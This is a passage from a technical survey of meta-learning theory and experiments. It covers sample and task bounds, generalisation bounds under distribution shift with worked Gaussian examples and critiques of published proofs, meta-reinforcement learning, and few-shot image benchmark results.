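Aliakbarpour and colleagues proved that a finite certificate number suffices for learning from a fixed number of samples per task. *On the ERM Principle in Meta-Learning* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for learners that choose from a finite list of values of θ and accept any θ that fits all the training samples. The condition involves only those unfittable sets that some other θ on the list can fit, since no other unfittable sets occur in a realisable environment.

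If this certificate number is finite, samples of that size are enough for the error to vanish as tasks are added. If it is infinite, the error can stay at 1/(m+1) or more for infinitely many values of m, however many tasks the learner sees. This happens because some sets of labeled points cannot be fit even though every m of their points can. For example, suppose there are m + 1 points and θ allows only classifiers that label exactly one of them 1. If a task labels every point 0, each of these classifiers has an error of at least 1/(m+1), but for any m of the points, the classifier that labels the remaining point 1 fits them all.

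The number of tasks, by contrast, must always grow at least like 1/ε, except in trivial cases. Suppose one task is very common and every θ on the list can solve it, while another has probability 1/n and only some θ can solve it. There is about a 37% chance that the n training tasks omit the second task. The learner then has to guess which θ can solve it, and a wrong guess gives an error of order 1/n.

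For some infinite lists, the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove that the problem is learnable. Alon and colleagues show this for a problem in which each task has a single point between 0 and 1 with the label 1, and θ is a finite set of points that should include this point for most future tasks. So no simple measure like the VC dimension can decide learnability for every family. Alon and colleagues leave environments that no θ fits perfectly to future work.

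### One sample per task in regression

Even and Massoulié (2025), in *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression*, found a similar exponential in a different problem. Their tasks are linear regressions with Gaussian inputs, no label noise and one sample each. The learner picks the k-dimensional subspace in which task vectors of limited length best fit all the samples. It finds the true subspace if the number of tasks n is at least of order d ln d · e^(ck), where the constant c depends on the accuracy and on how evenly the tasks cover the subspace. If n is below about e^(c′k), for another constant c′, then with probability 7/8 some subspace orthogonal to the true one fits the samples perfectly.

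A single label rarely rules out a wrong subspace when the subspace has many dimensions. If the task vectors have length 1, the label is typically about 1 in size, while the input's projection onto a candidate k-dimensional subspace has length about √k. Some task vector of length 1 in the wrong subspace can therefore reproduce almost any label, and the probability of an exception falls exponentially as k grows.

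In this regression problem the exponential comes from the method, because averaging y²xxᵀ recovers the subspace from about dk² tasks with one sample each. That average relies on Gaussian inputs and linear labels, whereas choosing the best fit also makes sense for other losses. For a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss used in classification, Even and Massoulié prove that the best-fitting subspace needs about dk samples in total and more than about k per task. If the tasks fall into k groups and those in each group share the same solution, the number of samples per task no longer has to grow with k.

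Finding the best-fitting subspace may be computationally intractable, and the theorems of Aliakbarpour and colleagues also ignore computing time. Even and Massoulié also analyse an efficiently solvable version that replaces the limit on the number of dimensions with a convex penalty. They report that it needs more than about √(dk) samples per task. For d = 1000 and k = 5, that is about 71, compared with 5 for the exact method and 1,000 for learning each task alone.

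## Bounds when the new tasks come from a different distribution

Most of the guarantees so far assume that new tasks come from the training environment 𝒯. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (Jose and Simeone, 2020) gives an example where this assumption fails. A health app learns from one group of users and then has to adapt to people from another population, where different health profiles are common. Some tasks that were frequent in training become rare, and others appear for the first time.

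Let 𝒰 be the environment of the new tasks. Its population meta-risk, L_𝒰(θ), is the same average as L_𝒯(θ), but over tasks from 𝒰. The *out-of-distribution meta-generalisation error* is L_𝒰(θ) − L̂(θ), averaged over the training data. It has two parts:

L_𝒰(θ) − L̂(θ) = [L_𝒰(θ) − L_𝒯(θ)] + [L_𝒯(θ) − L̂(θ)].

The first bracket is the added error from the shift. If all the training tasks come from 𝒯, they contain no information about 𝒰, and even learning 𝒯 perfectly would not remove this error. The second bracket is the in-distribution error, which shrinks with more tasks and more samples.

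### Moving the centre of the Gaussian tasks

In the Gaussian example, the task means have mean θ₀ and variance 1, and the rule takes the midpoint between θ and the mean of four data points. Suppose that the means of the new tasks are centred at θ₀ + Δ instead, with everything else unchanged. The best θ for 𝒰 is θ₀ + Δ, but the learner still estimates θ₀. Its population meta-risk on 𝒰 averages

4.5 + 0.25Δ² + 0.5/n.

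As n grows, this tends to 4.5 + 0.25Δ². The sample mean alone has a risk of 5 wherever the task means lie, so using the learned centre gives a higher risk once Δ² exceeds 2. At Δ = 2 the limiting risk is 5.5, and more training tasks would not change it.

For a fixed θ, the risk of the midpoint rule depends on 𝒰 only through the average squared distance between θ and the new task means. This average is 1 in 𝒯, and the rule has higher risk than the sample mean when the average exceeds 3. Either a shift of the centre or a wider spread of tasks around the same centre can cause this.

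The size of the out-of-distribution error is a poor guide to whether meta-learning still helps. Suppose that the centre stays at θ₀ but the noise variance falls from 4 to 1. The risk of the midpoint rule falls to about 1.31, below its training loss of about 3.5, so the error is negative. But the sample mean now has a lower risk, 1.25, because the midpoint rule was trained on noisier data and gives the four readings too little weight.

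A rule that gave more weight to the sample would have a lower risk. With Δ = 2, the best weight for the sample mean is 5/6, which gives a risk of 4.83. But on 𝒯 this weight is worse than ½, and a learner with data only from 𝒯 has no reason to choose it.

### A bound with three parts

Liu bounds the out-of-distribution error with mutual information. Let P be the distribution of the complete training data and Q the distribution the same data would have if the n tasks came from 𝒰. For a loss between 0 and 1, Theorem 1 limits the average of L̂(θ) − L_𝒰(θ) to

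√((I(θ, W₁…Wₙ; Z₁…Zₙ) + D(P‖Q)) / 2nm).

Liu subtracts in the opposite order from the definition above, so the printed inequality limits how far the test loss can fall *below* the training loss. The same argument with the sign reversed would limit how far the test loss can rise above the training loss, which is the harmful direction, so it is natural to read the theorem as a bound on the absolute value.

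The proof resembles the PAC-Bayes proof. It compares the real situation, in which θ and W depend on the training data, with a hypothetical one in which they are independent of data from 𝒰. The KL divergence between the two situations equals the mutual information plus D(P‖Q).

Liu then splits the bound into three terms:

√(D(τ‖τ′)/2) + √(I(θ; Z₁…Zₙ)/2nm) + √(Σᵢ I(Wᵢ; Zᵢ | θ)/2nm).

The first term measures the mismatch between a training task τ and a test task τ′. The other two also appear in the in-distribution bound, and measure how much information θ retains about the training tasks and each W retains about its own sample. With a suitable learner, these two terms shrink as data accumulate. The first term does not, because the divergence adds across independent tasks. D(P‖Q) therefore grows in proportion to n and cancels the n in the denominator.

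### Checking the mismatch term

Let P_Z and Q_Z be the distributions of one task's m-point sample under 𝒯 and under 𝒰. Liu derives the first term using D(P_Z‖Q_Z) = m · D(τ‖τ′), on the grounds that the m data points of a task are independent. They are independent once the task is fixed, but not when the task itself is random.

The Gaussian example shows the difference. Only the sample mean helps to tell the two environments apart. It has variance 1 + 4/m in both, and its centre moves by Δ. Two Gaussian distributions with the same variance v and centres Δ apart have a KL divergence of Δ²/(2v), so

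D(P_Z‖Q_Z) = Δ²m / (2(m + 4)).

With four samples this is Δ²/4, which equals ½ at the break-even point Δ² = 2 and 1 at Δ = 2. For single tasks at the two centres, one data point has variance 4 in each, so the divergence is Δ²/8, or 0.5 at Δ = 2. Multiplying by m = 4 gives 2 rather than 1, so the equation does not hold. It would hold if 𝒯 and 𝒰 contained one task each. When the tasks vary, a high sample mean could also come from an unusual task in 𝒯, which makes the environments harder to tell apart.

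The next table is for Δ = 2 and unlimited training tasks, with the sample mean weighted by m/(m + 4), the best weight for 𝒯. The last column is the increase in meta-risk from the shift, L_𝒰(θ) − L_𝒯(θ).

| Samples per task | D(P_Z‖Q_Z) | m · D(τ‖τ′) | Actual cost of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 8 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 50 | 0.006 |

With more samples, the new task's own data outweigh the wrong centre and the shift becomes harmless. The divergence instead grows with sample size, because a larger sample gives a better estimate of its task mean and so of the environment it likely came from. It levels off at 2, the divergence between the two distributions of task means.

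In this example, replacing D(P_Z‖Q_Z) by m times the single-task divergence makes the bound looser but still valid. Dividing by m is more serious because it can make the bound false. Suppose each task repeats a single bit, which is 1 in 90% of training tasks and 50% of test tasks, and the loss is the bit. W is fixed, so both information terms are zero. The average loss is 0.9 on training tasks and 0.5 on test tasks, a gap of 0.4. D(P_Z‖Q_Z) is 0.37 for every m, so with four samples per task Theorem 1 gives √(0.37/8) ≈ 0.21, about half the true gap. Without the division by m, the bound is √(0.37/2) ≈ 0.43, which is correct. The proof mistakenly treats all nm data points as independent, as do the proofs of the in-distribution bounds that divide by nm.

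Another step in the proof wrongly equates the risk of W on a task other than the one it adapted to with the meta-risk, which is its risk on the task it did adapt to. In the Gaussian example without any shift, the first is 5.5 and the meta-risk is 4.5. If adaptation helps, the first is larger, so the inequality would still hold in the direction the proof needs.

### Adding some tasks from the new environment

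Jose and Simeone had earlier obtained a bound that leaves out the division by m. For a loss between 0 and 1 and training tasks that all come from 𝒯, the absolute value of the average error is at most

(1/n) Σᵢ √((D(P_Z‖Q_Z) + I(θ; Zᵢ)) / 2) + a sample-level term.

In the Gaussian example with Δ² = 2, suppose the loss is capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With unlimited training tasks, the first part is 0.5 and the sample-level term is 0.27, for a total of 0.77. Without the shift, only the 0.27 would remain. The bound on the *excess* meta-risk, for the θ with the lowest training loss, counts the mismatch twice because the shift can change the meta-risk of both the learned θ and the best θ. The two mismatch terms add up to 1, so this bound is vacuous. Under the original loss, the true excess is 0.5 on a risk of 4.5.

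The paper also covers training sets that contain a few tasks from 𝒰. The learner minimises w times the average loss on the tasks from 𝒯 plus (1 − w) times the average loss on those from 𝒰. The mismatch term in the bound is then multiplied by w. This weighting requires knowing which environment each task comes from.

In the Gaussian example, the learned θ is a weighted average of the two groups' means, with weight w on the tasks from 𝒯. Those tasks shift θ away from the centre of 𝒰 by wΔ, while relying on a few tasks from 𝒰 makes it noisy. With the best w, an unlimited supply of tasks from 𝒯 helps as much as 2/Δ² extra tasks from 𝒰, which is two tasks when Δ = 1. In that case, the tasks from 𝒯 lower the risk from 5 to 4.67 if the learner has one task from 𝒰, and from 4.55 to 4.54 if it has ten. The best w depends on Δ, which the learner has to estimate from the same few tasks from 𝒰.

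Jose and Simeone also prove a PAC-Bayes version. Its mismatch term contains the sum, over the training tasks from 𝒯, of

ln(𝒯(τᵢ)/𝒰(τᵢ)),

the logarithm of how much more probable the task is in the training environment than in the test environment. Training tasks that would also be typical of 𝒰 thus give a better bound. On average each contributes the divergence between the environments themselves, which is Δ²/2 in the example and never less than the divergence between the samples. At Δ² = 2 and with all the weight on 𝒯, the mismatch costs about 0.71, compared with 0.5 in the average bound.

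As with other PAC-Bayes bounds, the learner can minimise a version of this one. In a numerical example, this method can beat minimising the weighted training loss alone when tasks and samples are few, and the two methods coincide as the data grow. The mismatch term does not depend on θ, so it does not affect the minimisation. The method protects against overfitting, but only the choice of w deals with the shift.

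### Total variation for MAML

Fallah and colleagues proved their rate of 1/(nm) for tasks that recur from training. The same paper has a theorem for a single new task τ′, based on total variation distance, written TV. F(θ) is the average loss over the n training tasks after one gradient step on K fresh samples, and F′(θ) is the corresponding loss on τ′. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then for every θ

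|F′(θ) − F(θ)| ≤ (4αG²/n) Σᵢ TV(τ′, τᵢ) + (M + 2αG²) TV(τ′, τ̄),

where α is the inner step size, G limits the size of the gradient, and τ̄ is the equal mixture of all the training tasks.

The first term covers the data used for adaptation, where the model is adjusted to each task separately. The second covers the data used for scoring. Without adaptation (α = 0), only the second term would remain, because a fixed model is affected only by the pooled data. Suppose that one training task contains only pictures of cats, another contains only pictures of dogs, and the new task is an equal mixture. The new task is then at distance 0 from τ̄ but ½ from each training task. A fixed model would do as well as before, while an adapted one might not.

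The bound does not depend on K because Fallah and colleagues draw the data points in pairs, one from τ′ and one from the training task τᵢ, so that the two points in a pair are identical as often as possible. They differ with probability TV(τ′, τᵢ), so on average K · TV of the K pairs differ. Each differing pair changes the average gradient by at most 2G/K, and K cancels. W therefore moves by at most 2αG · TV on average, and the loss changes by at most G times that. A more obvious proof would compare all K + 1 draws from each task as a group, but the total variation distance between the groups can grow in proportion to K.

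The trained θ has an excess loss on the new task of at most its excess loss on the recurring tasks plus twice the right-hand side. The first term can fall like 1/(nm). The second does not vanish even if τ′ comes from 𝒯, because tasks in the same environment differ from each other. In the unshifted Gaussian example, the total variation distance between two random tasks is 0.22 on average.

With prior information about τ′, the learner can weight the training tasks unequally. Fallah and colleagues show that putting more weight on tasks close to τ′ lowers the bound. But a few tasks then dominate, which reduces the effective number of tasks. In the Gaussian example with Δ = 2, weights proportional to 𝒰(τ)/𝒯(τ) would correct the shift, but by the usual rule of thumb n tasks would count as only about n · e^(−Δ²), so a thousand tasks would count as about 18. Computing these weights also requires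 knowing both environments.

### Wasserstein distance

KL divergence and total variation depend on the probabilities of outcomes but not on how far apart the outcomes are. If one task always produces 0.50 and another always produces 0.51, the KL divergence between them is infinite and the total variation distance is 1. Both would be the same if the values were 0.50 and 500. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, which is 0.01 for the first pair of tasks.

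*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this to environments. Turning 𝒯 into 𝒰 means moving probability from tasks τ to tasks τ′. The distance 𝕎(𝒯, 𝒰) is the smallest possible average Wasserstein distance between τ and τ′, weighted by the probability moved. In the shifted Gaussian example, each task has to move by Δ, so 𝕎(𝒯, 𝒰) = Δ, which is always finite and does not grow with m.

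Their adaptation rule is a transformer that sees m₀ examples of the new task in its prompt. If the loss and the predictor change by at most a constant factor times the change in their inputs, then the excess meta-risk on 𝒰 is at most of order

n^(−1/s) + m^(−1/d) + m₀^(−1/d) + 1/m + 2C · 𝕎(𝒯, 𝒰).

Here d is the total number of input and label coordinates, and s > 2 measures the environment's effective dimension. Only the last term depends on the shift, and it is proportional to the distance.

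The other terms fall slowly. In the paper's simulations each data point has 20 inputs and one label, so d = 21, and halving m^(−1/d) would take about two million times as many samples. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, that lower dimension replaces d, but s stays the same.

The constant C is a bigger problem for the mismatch term because it includes the factor by which a transformer can magnify a change in its prompt. The proof multiplies one factor per layer, and if the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer each have a sensitivity of 1, that layer's factor is 6. For twelve layers, the product is about two billion. A trained network may be far less sensitive, but Liu and colleagues do not give a smaller constant for that case.

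### Which measure to use

The table gives each measure's value for the Gaussian example with Δ = 2 and four samples per task.

| Measure of shift | Value at Δ = 2 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between samples (Jose and Simeone) | 1 | infinite if 𝒯 produces samples that 𝒰 cannot |
| Log-likelihood ratio of tasks (same paper) | 2 per task on average | requires the probability of each task in both environments |
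| Total variation between single tasks (Fallah and colleagues) | 0.38 for tasks at the two centres | equals 1 for any tasks that do not overlap |
| Wasserstein distance between environments (Liu and colleagues) | 2, in the units of the data | enters the bound with a constant that can be enormous |

The KL divergence in these bounds is taken from the training environment to the test environment, and the direction matters. Suppose a learner trains only on tasks about cats and then meets cats and birds equally often. The divergence is ln 2, which is finite because every training sample could also occur in the test environment. The mismatch term is √(ln 2/2) ≈ 0.59, large enough to allow for complete failure on the new half of the tasks. Now suppose the learner trains on both cats and birds and then meets only cats. This should be easier, but the divergence is infinite because bird samples never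 occur in the test environment 𝒰.

A learner with no data from 𝒰 cannot estimate any of these quantities, and estimation is still hard with a modest number of tasks from both environments. Two finite sets of continuous measurements almost never share a value, so comparing their empirical distributions directly gives an infinite KL divergence and a total variation distance of 1, even if the environments are identical. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets does approach the true one, but at the slow rates above. Jose and Simeone mention that work on ordinary transfer learning often uses distances tailored to the loss and the family of models, partly because these can be estimated from finite samples. The bounds Jose and Simeone derive contain distributions that are generally unknown.

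### Training broadly and testing narrowly

A common strategy is to train on as many kinds of task as possible and then use the learner on a few of them. Liu treats this as a separate case, in which the test tasks are a strict subset of the training tasks. The first theorem is of little use here because its mismatch term would never shrink and, as the example of cats and birds shows, may be infinite.

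Theorem 2 avoids the mismatch term by using conditional mutual information, here with a coin flip Uᵢ for each of n pairs of data sets. For a target task τ̂, let fᵢ be the difference between the losses on the two members, where a member counts only if it comes from τ̂. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the average, over target tasks and data, of

(1/n̂) Σᵢ √(I(fᵢ; Uᵢ | data) / 2m),

where n̂ is the number of training tasks that match τ̂.

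The gap in this theorem covers less than the usual one. For both members of a pair, the theorem measures the loss of W on the same points that W adapted to, so the gap excludes sample-level error and compares tasks the learner has seen with tasks it has not. A larger m need not shrink such a gap, so the m under the root is again doubtful.

Liu concludes that more training tasks may not help if few of them resemble the target, and that the bound could even get worse, since n grows while n̂ stays fixed. The formula does not quite support the second claim. If neither member of a pair comes from τ̂, then fᵢ is always zero and adds nothing to the sum. Unrelated tasks affect the bound only by changing θ, and they could well make the bound smaller, because each relevant task then has less influence on θ.

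However, a smaller gap would not make such tasks useful. In the Gaussian example, suppose the learner has ten tasks from the target environment, which give a risk of 4.55. If we add 90 tasks whose means are centred 2 units away and set θ to the average over all 100 tasks, θ moves 1.8 units towards the wrong centre and the risk rises to about 5.3, which is worse than using the sample mean alone. If the 90 extra tasks instead have the same centre as the target tasks but three times the spread, the risk falls to about 4.52. The benefit of extra tasks depends on whether they share the quantity that θ represents, not on how similar they are in general.

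### Reinforcement learning

In *meta-reinforcement learning*, each task is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a distribution of starting states, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and rewards, here between 0 and 1. For a robot in a maze, the task specifies where the robot starts, how its wheels respond and where the goal is. W is now a *policy*, which chooses actions, and the aim is a high return instead of a low loss. The return is the sum of the rewards, with a reward j steps ahead weighted by γʲ, so the return is at most 1/(1−γ).

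In this setting the data depend on the learner, because the policy determines which states the robot visits. According to Liu, two papers from 2022 prove guarantees for new tasks from the training environment. Rimon, Tamar and Adler bound the number of training tasks needed to learn a nearly Bayes-optimal policy, meaning one whose average return over the distribution of tasks is close to the best possible. Their method estimates that distribution from the training tasks. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman prove the same kind of guarantee using algorithmic stability. Neither paper covers new tasks from a different distribution. A nearly Bayes-optimal policy explores in a way that suits 𝒯, just as the midpoint rule weighted its data to suit 𝒯.

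Liu's Theorem 3 carries the three-part bound over to this setting. The average return on the training tasks exceeds the return on 𝒰 by at most

(1/(1−γ)) · [√(2D(𝒯‖𝒰)) + √(2I(θ; τ₁…τₙ)/n) + √((2/n) Σᵢ I(Wᵢ; τᵢ | θ))].

This version divides by n rather than nm, so it avoids the earlier problem. The theorem assumes that the return of a policy on a training task is known exactly, so there is no sample size m to divide by. The second term shrinks with more tasks if θ does not retain too much information about them. The third term remains even with unlimited tasks, because each policy must depend on its own task. The bound is vacuous when the bracket reaches 1. For returns limited to this range, the constants are twice as large as they need to be.

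Lemma 4 splits the mismatch into its sources. For episodes that run from step 0 to step H, with primes for the test environment,

D(𝒯‖𝒰) ≤ D(start‖start′) + (H+1) · max [D(transition‖transition′) + D(reward‖reward′)],

where the maximum is over all states and actions. A difference in the starting states counts once, since the robot starts once. A difference in the transitions or rewards can matter at every step.

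Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at each step the robot's wheels slip with probability 10% in training and 12% in the test. The divergence is 0.002 per step and 0.2 in total, so the mismatch term allows a loss of 63% of the maximum return. If the wheels slip 15% of the time in the test, the total divergence is 1.09 and the bound is vacuous. If instead only the starting state changes, with the probability of one of two positions rising from 10% to 15%, the mismatch term allows a loss of only 15% of the maximum.

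Liu contrasts this with Simchowitz and colleagues (2021), who studied agents that start with the wrong prior over tasks and measured the error by the total variation distance between the priors. According to Liu, total variation has no natural rule for separating the sources of a shift. Total variation distances can still be added step by step, but in the 12% example this gives 100 × 0.02 = 2, which is vacuous. The KL version is better for long episodes with small differences because it takes the square root after adding.

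The lemma's proof compares the paths of a single decision process from each environment. If 𝒯 and 𝒰 contain one process each and the two processes differ, the divergence between the environments as distributions over processes is infinite, while the right-hand side can be finite. The lemma therefore makes sense only as a statement about the paths that a policy produces. Even then, the right-hand side is often infinite. For example, if the reward is a fixed number for each state and action, moving the goal by one square makes it infinite, because a reward that is certain in training becomes impossible in the test. Liu acknowledges that these terms can be unbounded and gives a reinforcement-learning version of the broad-to-narrow theorem as an alternative.

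For a MAML-like method that adds random noise to every inner and outer update, Liu replaces the information terms with quantities one could estimate during training. Each outer step contributes log(1 + (step size × gradient spread / noise)²), summed over the parameters. More noise makes this contribution smaller but doesn't change the mismatch term, and more steps add to the total. If the ratio inside the square is 0.1 for each of a million parameters, a thousand outer steps contribute about 10 million, so the bound is vacuous with fewer than about 10 million training tasks.

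Liu also covers *offline* learning, in which the agent learns from recorded episodes. The theorem bounds the error in predicted future rewards by g. A further inequality then bounds the lost return by 2H√(C·g) plus a term for the training error, where C measures how well the recordings cover the situations the policy will meet. The mismatch part of g is 8H√(D(P_Z‖Q_Z)/m). With H = 100 and perfect coverage (C = 1), a value of one millionth for D(P_Z‖Q_Z)/m gives g = 0.8. The bound on lost return is then about 179, although the total reward in an episode cannot be much more than 100.

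## Measured performance on familiar and shifted task distributions

The bounds for shifted environments are mostly too loose to show how much a shift reduces performance in practice, so researchers have measured the effect experimentally. Most of the experiments use image classification, because one labelled collection of images can supply millions of tasks.

### N-way K-shot tasks

An *N-way K-shot* task has N classes and K labelled images of each, called the *support set*. The learner's score is its accuracy on other images of the same classes, called the *query set*.

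miniImageNet, a standard benchmark, has 100 classes of photographs: 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. A training task consists of five random classes out of the 64, and a test task of five out of the 20, so the learner always faces classes that it did not train on.

Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, argue that a benchmark with 64 training classes and different test classes tests a shifted environment. Suppose that training and test tasks came from one environment, which draws five classes at a time from a larger pool. With a pool of 100 classes, a thousand training tasks would almost certainly use all of them, leaving no new classes for testing. With a pool of a million, they would use nearly 5,000 different classes, not 64. Either way, the benchmark's tasks would be a very unlikely draw.

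The data points in meta-learning are tasks, and a random split of tasks would give the training and test tasks the same distribution, with the same classes on both sides. In miniImageNet, the classes were split at random instead, so no class appears in both training and test tasks. Setlur and colleagues therefore take 𝒯 to be all tasks from the 64 training classes and 𝒰 to be all tasks from the 20 test classes.

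This description treats the 64 training classes as fixed. If the random choice of those classes counts as part of the draw, each training task has the same distribution as a test task, but the training tasks are dependent because they all draw on the same 64 classes. Other benchmarks split by broad category (FC-100) or by data set, and their test tasks are shifted under either description.

Much of the theory assumes a single environment. Bai and colleagues, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all made that assumption in their theorems but ran experiments on benchmarks with disjoint classes.

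### Rankings that reverse

Some applications do have a single environment. In the handwriting benchmark FEMNIST, each of about 3,500 writers is a task, so splitting the writers at random splits the tasks at random. Setlur and colleagues built another such benchmark from Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs. Each task represents a shopper who likes shoes with two particular attributes, and the learner must separate these shoes from the rest. The attribute pairs for training and test shoppers are drawn from the same 36 attributes.

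The table compares four learners. Prototypical networks learn a feature map, average the features of each class's support images, and assign each query to the class with the nearest average. Two others fit a linear head to the learned features, one by ridge regression and the other with a support vector machine (SVM), which maximizes the margin between classes. The fourth is MAML without second derivatives. Accuracy is in per cent, with five examples per class for Zappos and miniImageNet and one for FEMNIST.

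| Method | FEMNIST | Zappos, 1,000 training tasks | Zappos, 50 training tasks | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 94.72 | 86.58 | 77.67 | 76.22 |
| Ridge regression | 94.71 | 85.56 | 74.75 | 77.20 |
| SVM | 94.22 | 85.12 | 74.06 | 77.72 |
| First-order MAML | – | 80.14 | 69.85 | 75.96 |

Prototypical networks beat the SVM by 3.6 points on Zappos with 50 training tasks and lose to it by 1.5 points on miniImageNet. This comparison alone does not show that the shift caused the reversal, because the problems also differ. Zappos tasks involve telling shoes a shopper likes from other shoes, while miniImageNet tasks involve telling five kinds of object apart. When Setlur and colleagues tested on shoppers with attributes that did not occur in training, prototypical networks still beat the SVM, 74.67% to 72.84%.

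Their modified benchmarks are better evidence because only the test classes change. For miniImageNet, they found about 700 unused photographs of each training class, and for three other benchmarks they set aside about a fifth of each training class's images. This let them score the same trained network on new tasks from the training classes and on tasks from the test classes. The methods again ranked differently on the two scores. On familiar classes, the four meta-learners ranked as they had on FEMNIST and Zappos. Two methods that first train an ordinary classifier on all the training classes beat every meta-learner on new classes, but not the best meta-learner on familiar ones.

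Training choices can also help on one kind of task and hurt on the other:

- A higher learning rate for first-order MAML gave better results on familiar classes, and a lower one on new classes.
- Training prototypical networks on tasks with more classes than the test tasks have improved accuracy on new classes and reduced it on familiar ones.
- Using the same support images for a class in every training task had the same effect, although it makes the training tasks less varied.

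### Choosing a model on shifted validation tasks

Researchers usually save several versions of θ during training and keep the one with the highest accuracy on the validation classes. Those classes differ from both the training and test classes, so the validation tasks come from a third environment. In one miniImageNet run by Setlur and colleagues, test accuracy declined after 30 rounds of training but validation accuracy did not.

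On FC-100, the version with the best validation accuracy scored lower on the test classes than the best available version, by 0.7 points for prototypical networks, 0.9 for first-order MAML, 1.1 for the SVM and 1.2 for ridge regression. Part of this loss would occur without any shift, since the version that scores best on a particular test set does so partly by luck. But the best results of the four methods often differed by less than 1.5 points, so the choice of version could change which method appeared best.

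Another option is to select the model version using new tasks from the *training* classes. This worked well for prototypical networks on tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark. For the SVM on CIFAR-FS, accuracy on familiar classes kept rising while accuracy on new classes fell, so selecting this way would have given a much worse version than selecting on the validation classes did.

### Too few test classes

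A benchmark with 20 test classes can also rank two methods wrongly by chance. Setlur and colleagues drew 20 test classes at random, 100 times, from a pool of 120 unused classes on which prototypical networks and ridge regression differed by 0.5 points. In 15% of the draws, the worse method scored higher, and in 25% the better method's lead was more than 0.5 points too large.

More test tasks would not have helped, because each comparison already used 20,000 tasks and 20 classes yield only 15,504 different sets of five. The number of classes is what matters. With a pool of 552 classes, 20 test classes gave the wrong order in 20% of draws, while a similar comparison with 160 test classes gave the right order every time. Even when the true difference was one point, 20 test classes gave the wrong order in 10% of draws.

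The usual confidence intervals treat test tasks as independent even when the tasks reuse the same images. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (2024) re-examined 114 comparisons that looked conclusive with these intervals. A test that compared both methods on the same tasks, without reusing images, failed to confirm about 11% of them, and in one case the other method won.

### Benchmarks with many data sets

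*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a larger and more varied benchmark of ten image collections, including photographs, handwritten characters, drawings, fungi and traffic signs. Later users added three more. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes the standard procedure, in which learners train either on eight of the collections, with the other five as unseen domains, or on the ImageNet photographs alone. Performance on new classes from a known collection can thus be measured separately from performance on new collections.

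*Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021) merged Meta-Dataset with VTAB, a benchmark for adapting pre-trained models, to test transfer learning and meta-learning on the same tasks. In the results reported by *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021), the best meta-learner scored 73.9% on the Meta-Dataset part and 51.4% on the VTAB part. BiT, a conventionally pre-trained network, scored 71.5% and 64.3%, and prototypical networks scored 60.3% and 40.2%. The methods used different networks, so the training objective accounts for only part of these differences.

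### Meta-learning against ordinary pre-training

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, removed that confound by training the same network with MAML and as an ordinary classifier on 21 benchmarks, with the same optimiser and until both converged. Measured in standard deviations of accuracy across tasks, pre-training was ahead by 0.09 on average on benchmarks with similar tasks, and MAML was ahead by 0.1 on benchmarks with diverse tasks. Statisticians usually call anything below 0.2 small. But among the benchmarks with similar tasks, pre-training led by over one standard deviation on flowers and textures, and MAML led by up to one on aircraft. Task diversity therefore explains little about which method wins on a particular benchmark.

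On Meta-Dataset, ordinary training's lead over prototypical networks grew with the training set. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested both on five-way, five-shot tasks from every collection except ImageNet, using the nearest-average rule that prototypical networks train for. After training on the 64 classes of miniImageNet, ordinary classifiers scored 67.0% and prototypical networks 63.7%. With a larger network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the scores were 79.0% and 68.4%. Training θ for the adaptation rule therefore gave a worse θ for that rule than ordinary training did, at least when the test tasks came from other collections.

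The study also combined each of more than twenty training runs with eight adaptation rules. The training runs ranked in nearly the same order under every rule, allowing for overlapping confidence intervals. If this holds in general, designers can improve training and adaptation separately, which removes one of the main arguments for the meta-objective. The study also explains why benchmarks favoured different rules. Adapting the whole network helps most when support sets are large and the shift is strong, and neither is true of miniImageNet.

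Evidence from other kinds of data is more favourable to meta-learning. In *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, meta-learning had its clearest advantage over ordinary deep learning under strong shift or with little data. With plenty of data from the new task, a separate model trained for that task performed better than both.

### What large pre-trained models changed

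*Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied meta-learning to networks pre-trained on large image collections. On one-shot miniImageNet tasks, prototypical networks reached 93.1% and MetaOptNet, the family that includes the SVM learner, reached 92.2%. On CIFAR-FS, the scores were 81.1% and 70.2%. Prototypical networks, the simplest method, now performed best, whereas the SVM learner had led on new classes with small networks.

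Some of the high scores on miniImageNet come from overlap, because the models were pre-trained on ImageNet, which contains the test classes. Overlap is probably not the main reason, though, since a model pre-trained on a separate collection of captioned photographs did about as well.

The gain from meta-training depended on whether the test tasks were familiar. On Meta-Dataset, a pre-trained network with the nearest-average rule scored 67.4% without meta-training. Meta-training on eight of the ten collections raised this to 78.4%, but meta-training on ImageNet alone raised it only to 68.4%. Fine-tuning the network meta-trained on ImageNet on each task's support set raised its score to 77.5%.

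That last figure required choosing a learning rate using five extra labelled tasks from each test collection, which a user with a single new task would not have. Without such tasks, the choice of rate can make results worse. For the version trained on eight collections, one fixed learning rate lowered the average from 78.4% to 76.1%, while choosing the rate separately for each collection raised it to 83.1%.

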